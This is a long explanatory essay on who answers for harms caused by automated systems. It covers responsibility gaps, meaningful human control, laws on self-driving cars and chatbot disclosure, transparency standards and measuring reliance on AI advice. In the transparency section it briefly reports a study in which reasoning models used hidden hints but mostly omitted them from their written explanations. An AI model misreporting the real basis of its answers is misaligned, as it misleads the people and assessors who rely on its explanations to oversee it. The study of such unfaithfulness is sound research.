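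The argument fits the payment agent fairly well. Its developers trained a language model on examples, and neither they nor the shop can tell from the model how the agent will treat a particular forged invoice. Unlike the lifts, the agent may not keep learning while in use, but Matthias was already troubled that people can discover a neural network's behaviour only by testing it. The argument fits a supervised car less well. The driver can't predict which shadow the car will mistake for an obstacle, but her job is to watch the car and correct it, so a responsibility gap opens only when she has no time to correct it.

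Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend even to the new machines. This is easier to accept when we demand a correction from a machine than when we blame it. If the shop retrains its payment agent after the fraud, the agent may do better next time, but it hasn't answered to anyone for what happened.

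Another, simpler reply is that Matthias requires too much control. He argues that a known error rate wouldn't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But people often answer for risks they knowingly take. A shop that knows its agent misdirects one payment in a thousand can cap the amounts, buy insurance or go back to paying by hand. It can't foresee which payment will go wrong, but it chose to take the risk, so it can fairly bear the loss.

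Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, mostly together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. Matthias mentions that society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance. A gap in blame remains when everyone took reasonable care and something terrible happened anyway, but such cases existed long before machines could learn.

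### The moral crumple zone

After a bad accident, the more common problem may be that people blame someone too quickly. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls the operator a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

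One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Research had also shown for decades that pilots lose skill and awareness when automation does most of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so only the pilots were left to blame.

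In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in one crucial tank, so they had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspaper headlines blamed human error.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Its operators escaped most of the blame. Apart from patients' reports of pain, they had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only about two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Blame therefore seems most likely to fall on an operator when the accident is sudden and public and she appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

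The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was in that position. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The clerk who approved the forged invoice could easily end up in a similar position, because the shop's log shows her name and the time of her click but not that she had only thirty seconds for each request.

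Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her cases are famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is. People with limited control also still have some, and she accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. A fair test for the clerk would be whether most competent clerks, with the same screen and the same thirty seconds, would have noticed the forgery. If not, the shop should change the job before it disciplines her.

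### Meaningful human control

If blame should follow control, it matters what kind of control is required. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and argue that a person isn't in control merely because she is present or because the system waits for her to press a button.

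*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. One example of a system failing this requirement is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them, so it had learned to detect snow and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

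A payment agent can fail in the same way. If it has learned that genuine invoices carry the supplier's logo and a valid order number, it responds to how an invoice looks, not to whether the shop owes that account money. The shop won't notice the difference until someone copies the logo. For a supervised car, tracking means the steering and braking must respond to a pedestrian wherever she crosses, not only where pedestrians usually cross.

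The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should follow society's traffic rules rather than one driver's interpretation of them. They also point out that designers can change the surroundings instead of the system. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The shop could likewise allow its agent to pay only accounts already on file.

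*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. She doesn't have to be in control at the moment of failure. A drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

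The most useful part of this condition is the requirement that the same person understand both things. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, even though the two groups together know everything it requires. The shop could be in the same situation. The software company knows that the agent doesn't check bank details but considers payments the shop's responsibility. The clerk knows that payments are her responsibility but thinks the agent checks the bank details.

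The manufacturer of a supervised car knows the system's limits, while the driver knows that she is responsible for the driving. Telling the driver about those limits is not always enough, since some of the drivers who hit an obstacle in the test-track study had been told. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add training, licensing, and research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do what designers expect of them.

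A system that meets both conditions may still do harm. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is guilty for that reason. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. They are therefore more useful for finding out that nobody understands the whole arrangement than for certifying that a product is acceptable.

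### Checking an arrangement for consistency

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, presents an engineering scheme that turns the same concern into a rule a team can apply. It relates meaningful human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. The core of the scheme took shape earlier, around 2011, in HAVEit, a European research project on cars that share the driving with a person.

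In the scheme, *ability* means having the skill and the resources to do something, including enough time. It is therefore broader than the capability of a machine. Authority is permission, and *control* means actually influencing what happens. Others assign responsibility to someone beforehand and judge her by it afterwards. The consistency rule is:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be responsible for more than they are permitted to control, or be permitted to control more than they are able to. Responsibility, permission and ability are treated here as shares of a task, not measured quantities, so the rule works best when a team applies it to one duty at a time. Under the scheme, whoever has more of the control should also carry more of the responsibility. When a machine has the control, that responsibility should fall to the people and organisations behind it.

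| Duty | Ability | Authority | Who must answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk rings each supplier that changes its bank details | Yes | Yes | Clerk | Consistent |
| Clerk checks 120 payments an hour | No, with 30 seconds for each | Yes | Clerk | Faulty: she lacks the ability |
| Clerk stops a payment that she has recognised as fraud | Yes | No, only a manager can | Clerk | Faulty: she lacks the authority |
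| Agent pays accounts that it can't verify | No | Yes | Shop | Faulty: the agent has too much authority |
| Level 2 driver takes over steering without warning | Only if she has been watching | Yes | Driver | Faulty if people can't keep watching |
| Level 3 user takes over after a warning | Yes, if the warning is long enough | Yes | User, once the warning time is over | Consistent, on that condition |

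Each fault suggests a different remedy. The clerk with 120 payments an hour needs fewer payments or less responsibility for them, rather than a warning about vigilance. The clerk who can't stop a fraudulent payment needs a cancel button, and the agent needs a list of approved accounts.

The HAVEit designers knowingly broke their own rule in one case. In an emergency that developed too fast for the driver, the car could take over, but the law at the time required that the driver still be able to override it. The driver therefore kept authority she could no longer use well. Inagaki and Sheridan question the principle behind such laws, that a person must always have final authority over automation. They argue that whether it is right depends on the context, because human abilities are limited.

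The scheme also covers what each side assumes about the other. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats her as in control, nobody is steering. The HAVEit cars therefore kept driving until they detected that the driver had taken over, for example by sensing her hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal. Similarly, a payment agent could hold each payment until the clerk has opened the invoice.

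The inequality has a loophole, because it holds even when nobody is responsible. If the shop excused the clerk and the software company disclaimed all liability, no one would have too much responsibility, but the supplier would still be unpaid. A team should therefore ask who answers for each duty, as well as who shouldn't. Tracing is a good supplement because it requires at least one person who does answer for it.

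### Three legal answers

Legislators and courts have to decide who is responsible. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to the consistency rule. It covers vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this entity or suspend the authorisation if the vehicle drives badly.

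Some self-driving features need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take over but isn't driving. While the feature is on, she generally commits no offence because of how the car drives, though she keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover ends. Where a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees its journeys.

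A separate, earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, so an injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before she is paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer.

The user's protection depends on the class of the feature. A driver using a Level 2 feature has none because she must monitor the car, even if it behaves much like an authorised car on the same road. The government, not the manufacturer, decides which cars qualify. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

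An American jury can divide the fault for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

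Tesla blamed the driver, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. This time the victims were bystanders, and the judge let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective.

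In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Compensatory damages were about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury concluded that the design and rollout of Autopilot helped make driver inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

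At Level 2 the driver has to supervise. The verdict didn't change that, but it did reject the idea that the driver's role settles every other question of responsibility. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing, and the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages compare how much the driver and Tesla each contributed to the crash. A company can contribute less than the driver and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so the objection needs a separate argument that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible. The foundation also claims this, and that claim seems more important.

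The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, at most about $128 million. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed a brief supporting Tesla.

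McGee didn't become a moral crumple zone for Tesla, partly because an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Without data from the car, a jury has much less to go on beyond what the driver did. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

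The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals only with compensation. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new text expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release, and manufacturers can be liable for defects in later updates that they control. A manufacturer of self-adjusting lifts therefore couldn't avoid paying for an injury just because the lifts had changed their own settings.

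The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida verdict. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a bystander, the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the bystander. The manufacturer may have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the driver.

The directive doesn't help the shop with its wrong payment, because only individuals can claim and it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. The shop would have to rely on its bank, its insurance or its contract with the software company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that come onto the market after that date.

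### A name for each action

With AI agents, it may be unclear who asked for what. An employee can give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, which then makes a payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that each handover should explicitly transfer authority and responsibility, and that records should let people trace an outcome back along the chain. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, likewise asks organisations to assign responsibility for their agents to people and to keep those people meaningfully accountable.

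For the forged invoice, such a record might show that the agent prepared the payment and the clerk approved it. It might also show that the finance manager had authorised the agent to make payments of up to $5,000 and answers for what it does within that limit. That record is fairer than a log that contains only the clerk's name. It may also prevent some losses, because a finance manager who knows her name will be attached to every payment has good reason to ask whether the agent checks bank details.

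But naming someone doesn't give her the means to prevent harm. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that organisations might put people without meaningful control into a chain of agents merely to absorb liability. The shop could list the clerk as answerable for all 120 payments an hour, and its record would be complete and accurate even though the arrangement was unfair. The US Defense Department's questionnaire is better here because it covers the person's power to act as well as her name.

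A record could show how much power the clerk had to act on each payment by listing how long she had to decide, what her screen showed, how many other requests were waiting, and whether she could have stopped the payment. An investigator who saw that she had thirty seconds would have a reason to talk to whoever set her workload.

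## What should the system disclose, and how far should people trust it?

The information on the clerk's screen matters before she approves a payment as well as in an investigation afterwards. If she sees only a supplier's name and an amount, she can do little except trust the agent. If the screen also shows that the bank details are new and that the agent hasn't checked them, she can do something useful with her thirty seconds.

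Transparency is easier to rate when a framework splits it into separate disclosures. Five matter in most arrangements: that the system is an AI, what it is doing now, what it will do next, how sure it is, and why it acts as it does. The question set from Partnership on AI covers all of these except what the system is doing now. Drivers need that information, although chatbot users can usually manage without it.

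| Disclosure | Customer asking a chatbot about a return | Driver using a Level 2 feature |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | At the start, and whenever she asks | Rarely an issue, since she turned it on |
| What it is doing now | When it acts, for example by cancelling an order | All the time, above all whether it is steering |
| What it will do next | Before any step that she can't undo | Before a manoeuvre, and before it reaches its limits |
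| How sure it is | With the answer, before she acts on it | Early enough for her to take over |
| Why | With the answer, ideally with a link to the policy | In a word or two at the time, in full after the trip |

If a driver learns only half a second before a bend that the system can't handle it, the information is accurate but too late to use. Remote operators need early warning too. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a robotaxi that alerts a remote operator when it has left its operating conditions or is about to. The advance alert is much more useful because it gives the operator time to look.

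Short explanations can help a driver even in the moment. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages on 64 people in a simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so asking drivers which version they preferred would not have identified the safest one.

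### A scale for five audiences

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that rates transparency from 0 to 5. The standard covers systems from robot toys and vehicles to chatbots and software that recommends loans. Under the draft's definition, information counts towards transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and presented in a form its audience can understand.

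Different people need different information, so a system gets a separate rating for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table paraphrases a shortened version of the levels for robots, covering two of these audiences.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
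| 2 | An interactive simulation of that behaviour | A time-stamped log of sensor data, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks whether each feature is present. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything at levels 1 to 3. This isn't true of the levels for users, where a robot could, for example, explain its last action without having a manual. A robot rated 3 for users therefore has a particular feature, but it isn't necessarily more transparent overall than one rated 2.

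As an example, Winfield and colleagues rate RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes. It gets levels 1 and 2 for users because parents have a manual and an online guide that cover risks such as a child's addiction to the toy. It gets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, and level 2 for each of the other three audiences. The rating for investigators depends on a log that was not in the original design and was added only after an ethical risk assessment. The result is a profile of ratings by audience. Winfield and colleagues warn that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, because level 1 for a single audience is enough to qualify.

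The scheme's best feature is that it considers each audience separately. The shop's payment agent might keep an excellent log for investigators while showing the clerk almost nothing, and a single transparency score would hide this difference. The scheme also requires designers to justify what they leave out. In a second example, a company planning a hospital vacuum cleaner decides not to record the reasons for the vacuum's decisions because the machine has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn.

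But none of the user levels, at least in the shortened version, requires a system to show how sure it is, which may be the most useful thing for a user to know. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, includes this in a three-level model. At level 1 an operator can see the agent's current actions and plans, at level 2 its reasoning, and at level 3 what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with operators who each managed several unmanned vehicles and had to choose between an agent's first and second recommendations. The first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Operators chose better when the agent was more transparent, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

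Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the robots of 2021. The final standard, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), came out the following March, eight months before ChatGPT. Any chatbot can now give a fluent answer to "why did you just do that?", but it is much less certain that the answer meets the draft's requirement of honesty. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into test questions and picked out the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Those models are no longer current, but the experiment shows that an assessor who checks only whether a system explains itself could rate it highly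 even if its explanations leave out the real cause.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Legislators have concentrated on the simplest disclosure, that the person is dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI by the time the interaction begins. *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026) reports fines of up to €15 million for breaches.

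The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to tell people they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. It can't be just a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" or a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". Reminders are likely to be necessary where people are vulnerable, may become attached to the system, or are more likely to be misled, as with financial advice, health advice and complaints handling. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

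Providers needn't disclose what is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. The exception covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public, so the shop has to label its returns chatbot.

If the clerk who uses an assistant for customer email properly reviews a draft and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with her, and the shop doesn't have to disclose the AI. The shop still has to disclose it if a person could step in but doesn't. A clerk who approves a reply every thirty seconds may not be reviewing properly, and if she isn't, the shop has to notify its customers. The duty to disclose depends on how carefully a person reviews the drafts, which a regulator can't tell from the message.

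Under the Commission's reading, AI agents have an additional duty to disclose whom they are acting for, as well as that they are AIs. If the payment agent writes to the coat supplier about a suspicious invoice, the supplier should learn that the message comes from an AI acting for the shop, and therefore who is responsible for it.

American disclosure law varies by state and type of chatbot. For commercial chatbots, DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the rules as of January. Maine requires a notice if a consumer might mistake the bot for a person. New Jersey's rule applies only to selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, so a question about a return may fall outside it. California's applies only if the business intends to deceive the customer to encourage a transaction, and that intent is hard to prove. In Utah, a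 seller using generative AI must disclose it if the consumer asks. Hiding the bot may also count as deception under general consumer law if the customer doesn't expect a bot and knowing about it would affect her choice.

A newer group of laws covers *companion chatbots*, which keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 such laws by September 2026, three already in effect and the rest due in 2027. All 12 require disclosure, and all but Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes.

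Even the two best-known laws differ in their details. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot was human. For users the operator knows are minors, an analysis for the California Legislature describes reminders at least every three hours, including one to take a break. A later New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, with widely differing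 definitions of "chatbot", so the rules are likely to vary further.

These duties protect people from deception, which is reason enough to have them. The Commission also wants them to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust, but they can help only a little with this because a notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. Jake Moffatt couldn't have learned from such a notice that Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the bereavement policy.

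Disclosure can also lower trust regardless of the system's quality. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a person or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when customers didn't know what it was. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Some customers may have objected to a sales call from a machine, which is their right. But the sales pitch was the same, so its quality can't explain the drop. The drop also shows why some businesses won't disclose their use of chatbots unless the law requires it.

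### What calibrated trust means

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. According to Lee and See, trust rests on three kinds of information about a system: its *performance* (what it does and how reliably), its *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and its *purpose* (why its designers built it).

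For a customer of the online shop, performance is how often its chatbot has stated the returns policy correctly. Process includes whether the chatbot looks up the current policy or produces an answer from its training. Purpose is whether the shop wants to help customers get refunds or discourage them from asking. A chatbot could do well on performance and process but still deserve suspicion because of its purpose, for example if it answers accurately but never tells customers when they are entitled to a refund.

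*Calibrated* trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of questions about domestic returns correctly but only 60% of those about returns from abroad. A customer who expects it to be right about 80% of the time on everything isn't far wrong on average, but she will double-check the domestic answers too much and the others too little.

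One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable of its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The equipment began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated this in small letters on a display, but the officers didn't notice. They relied on the estimated position for more than a day, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The crew had good reason to trust the equipment, which had been very reliable, but their trust was badly misplaced once the cable failed. Anyone rating the equipment's transparency by checking whether it displayed such a change would have found that it did, even though the officers missed it.

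*Trustworthiness*, unlike trust, is a property of the system and the organisation behind it rather than of the person who depends on them. Partnership on AI bases an AI's trustworthiness on properties such as competence, safety, authority and authenticity, the last meaning that the AI comes from the organisation it claims to represent. A fraudster's chatbot that imitates the shop's may win a great deal of trust without being trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, and that this includes refusing trust to those who don't deserve it.

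Much of the research has aimed to increase trust. Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Trust Literature Review* tagged 50 of its 78 articles as being about promoting trust and only 13 as being about what changes when trust is present. The review also disputed the common reasoning that explanations will show people a system is trustworthy and that they will then use it. It found that simplified accounts of an AI's inner workings hadn't generally been shown to help or even to increase trust.

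The reviewers' most important finding for classification is that the articles studied different things. Most didn't define AI, and the systems differed in their users, in what those users had to trust, and in whether the stakes were high or low. A study showing that people trust film recommendations more when they come with reasons is little evidence of whether a driver should trust automated steering. Partnership on AI therefore suggested studying trust in particular features and uses of AI, and offered its question set as a way to tell them apart. These differences are probably the strongest argument for classifying arrangements before measuring trust in them.

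The review also found too little attention to trust in institutions. Most customers can't judge a language model, so they tend to judge the company that offers it. Moffatt may well have trusted Air Canada more than its chatbot, and he was right to expect the airline to take responsibility for the chatbot's answer, even though the answer was wrong.

### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask people about it. Reliance is easier to observe. *Overreliance* can be defined as the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and *underreliance* as the share of right ones they reject.

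Suppose an AI assistant advises a clerk whether to pay or refuse each of 100 refund claims, and each claim has one right answer. The assistant is right about 80 of them. The clerk accepts 72 of those 80 recommendations and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects | Rate of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right recommendations | 72 | 8 | Underreliance: 8 of 80, or 10% |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 6 | 14 | Overreliance: 6 of 20, or 30% |

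With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The clerk therefore ends up with 72 + 14 = 86 right answers, six more than if she had accepted everything. In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the rate of underreliance and *o* the rate of overreliance, the share of right final answers is:

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

The clerk accepted 78 of 100 recommendations, which is close to the assistant's accuracy. This match can suggest well-calibrated trust, but it doesn't show that the clerk can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A colleague who accepted 78 at random would expect to get only about 67 answers right, because she would reject good and bad recommendations at the same rate. Her trust would have no resolution in Lee and See's sense.

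The value of the clerk's checking also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If a new version is right 98 times out of 100 and her two rates stay the same, she will catch one or two errors but overrule about ten correct recommendations. She will end up with about 90 right answers, eight fewer than the assistant alone. An upgrade can therefore make her checking harmful, unless she learns to object less often.

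These rates treat all errors as equal, which is tolerable for refunds of similar size but not for a car, where one failure to intervene can matter more than a hundred unnecessary interventions. They also count a person as relying on a recommendation even if she would have reached the same answer herself. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by recording each person's answer before and after she sees the advice. They then count how often she switches when she was wrong and the AI was right, and how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. This is more accurate but requires people to do every task twice, so it suits experiments better than everyday work.

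### Do explanations and confidence statements help?

Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendations as well as its right ones, even though a bad answer should come with bad reasons that help people reject it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants used an AI about as accurate as they were at judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions.

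Language models have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help, and varied whether the model's answers were right, included an explanation, or cited sources. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

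The effort of checking seems to account for much of the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI over five experiments. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took nearly as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it. The shop's chatbot should therefore show the customer the one sentence of the policy that covers her case. She can check it in seconds, and it would probably help her more than three paragraphs of reasoning, even though those would look more transparent.

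*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several professions, describes a similar problem in hospitals. Detailed explanations are meant to reduce one risk but can increase another, because they add to the load on busy clinicians, and overloaded clinicians fall back on shortcuts such as accepting the recommendation.

Confidence statements have a somewhat better but still mixed record. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above a threshold. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed the model more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, so their trust was better calibrated. But their final predictions were no more accurate. The model tended to be unsure about the same people who puzzled the participants, so knowing when to doubt it didn't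 help them find a better answer. Explaining individual predictions improved neither calibration nor accuracy.

The way a system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the system expressing doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong, because people would learn to ignore hedges if every answer had one.

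Confident prose can lead people to trust a system too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model often had useful information about its own reliability that its usual wording did not convey.

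Designers can also show a system's confidence without words. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people research cars with either a traditional search engine or one based on a language model. People using the language model were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but they did much worse when it gave wrong information. Colour-coding its answers by confidence helped people notice the errors.

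Another approach is to make people think before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. In one design, participants had to make their own decision first, and in another they had to wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs least favorably. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may well increase overreliance.

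Nearly all of these experiments were short, had low stakes for the participants and included frequent errors. Someone who sees a wrong answer every few minutes has good reason to stay alert, but a clerk whose assistant errs once a month does not. The drivers watched the road less after a few weeks with a reliable Volvo, which suggests that the clerk would also check less over time. Overreliance could therefore be considerably worse at work than in the laboratory, and the experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

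### Does trust belong in a classification?

There is a good case for leaving trust out of a classification. Trust describes a person at a moment, while a classification is supposed to describe an arrangement that many people will use for months. Two customers can trust the same chatbot to very different degrees. A customer's trust can also drop suddenly, since people often abandon an accurate system after seeing it make a single mistake, which Ahmed and colleagues list as *algorithm aversion*. An answer to Partnership on AI's question about whether both sides are trusting would therefore be out of date almost immediately.

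The best reply is that a framework can rate how much trust is *warranted*. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper also says people trust a system to do something in particular, such as stating the returns policy correctly, and not in general. How reliably the chatbot does that, and whether the customer gets the information she needs to notice a mistake in time, are properties of the arrangement and don't depend on how a particular customer feels that day.

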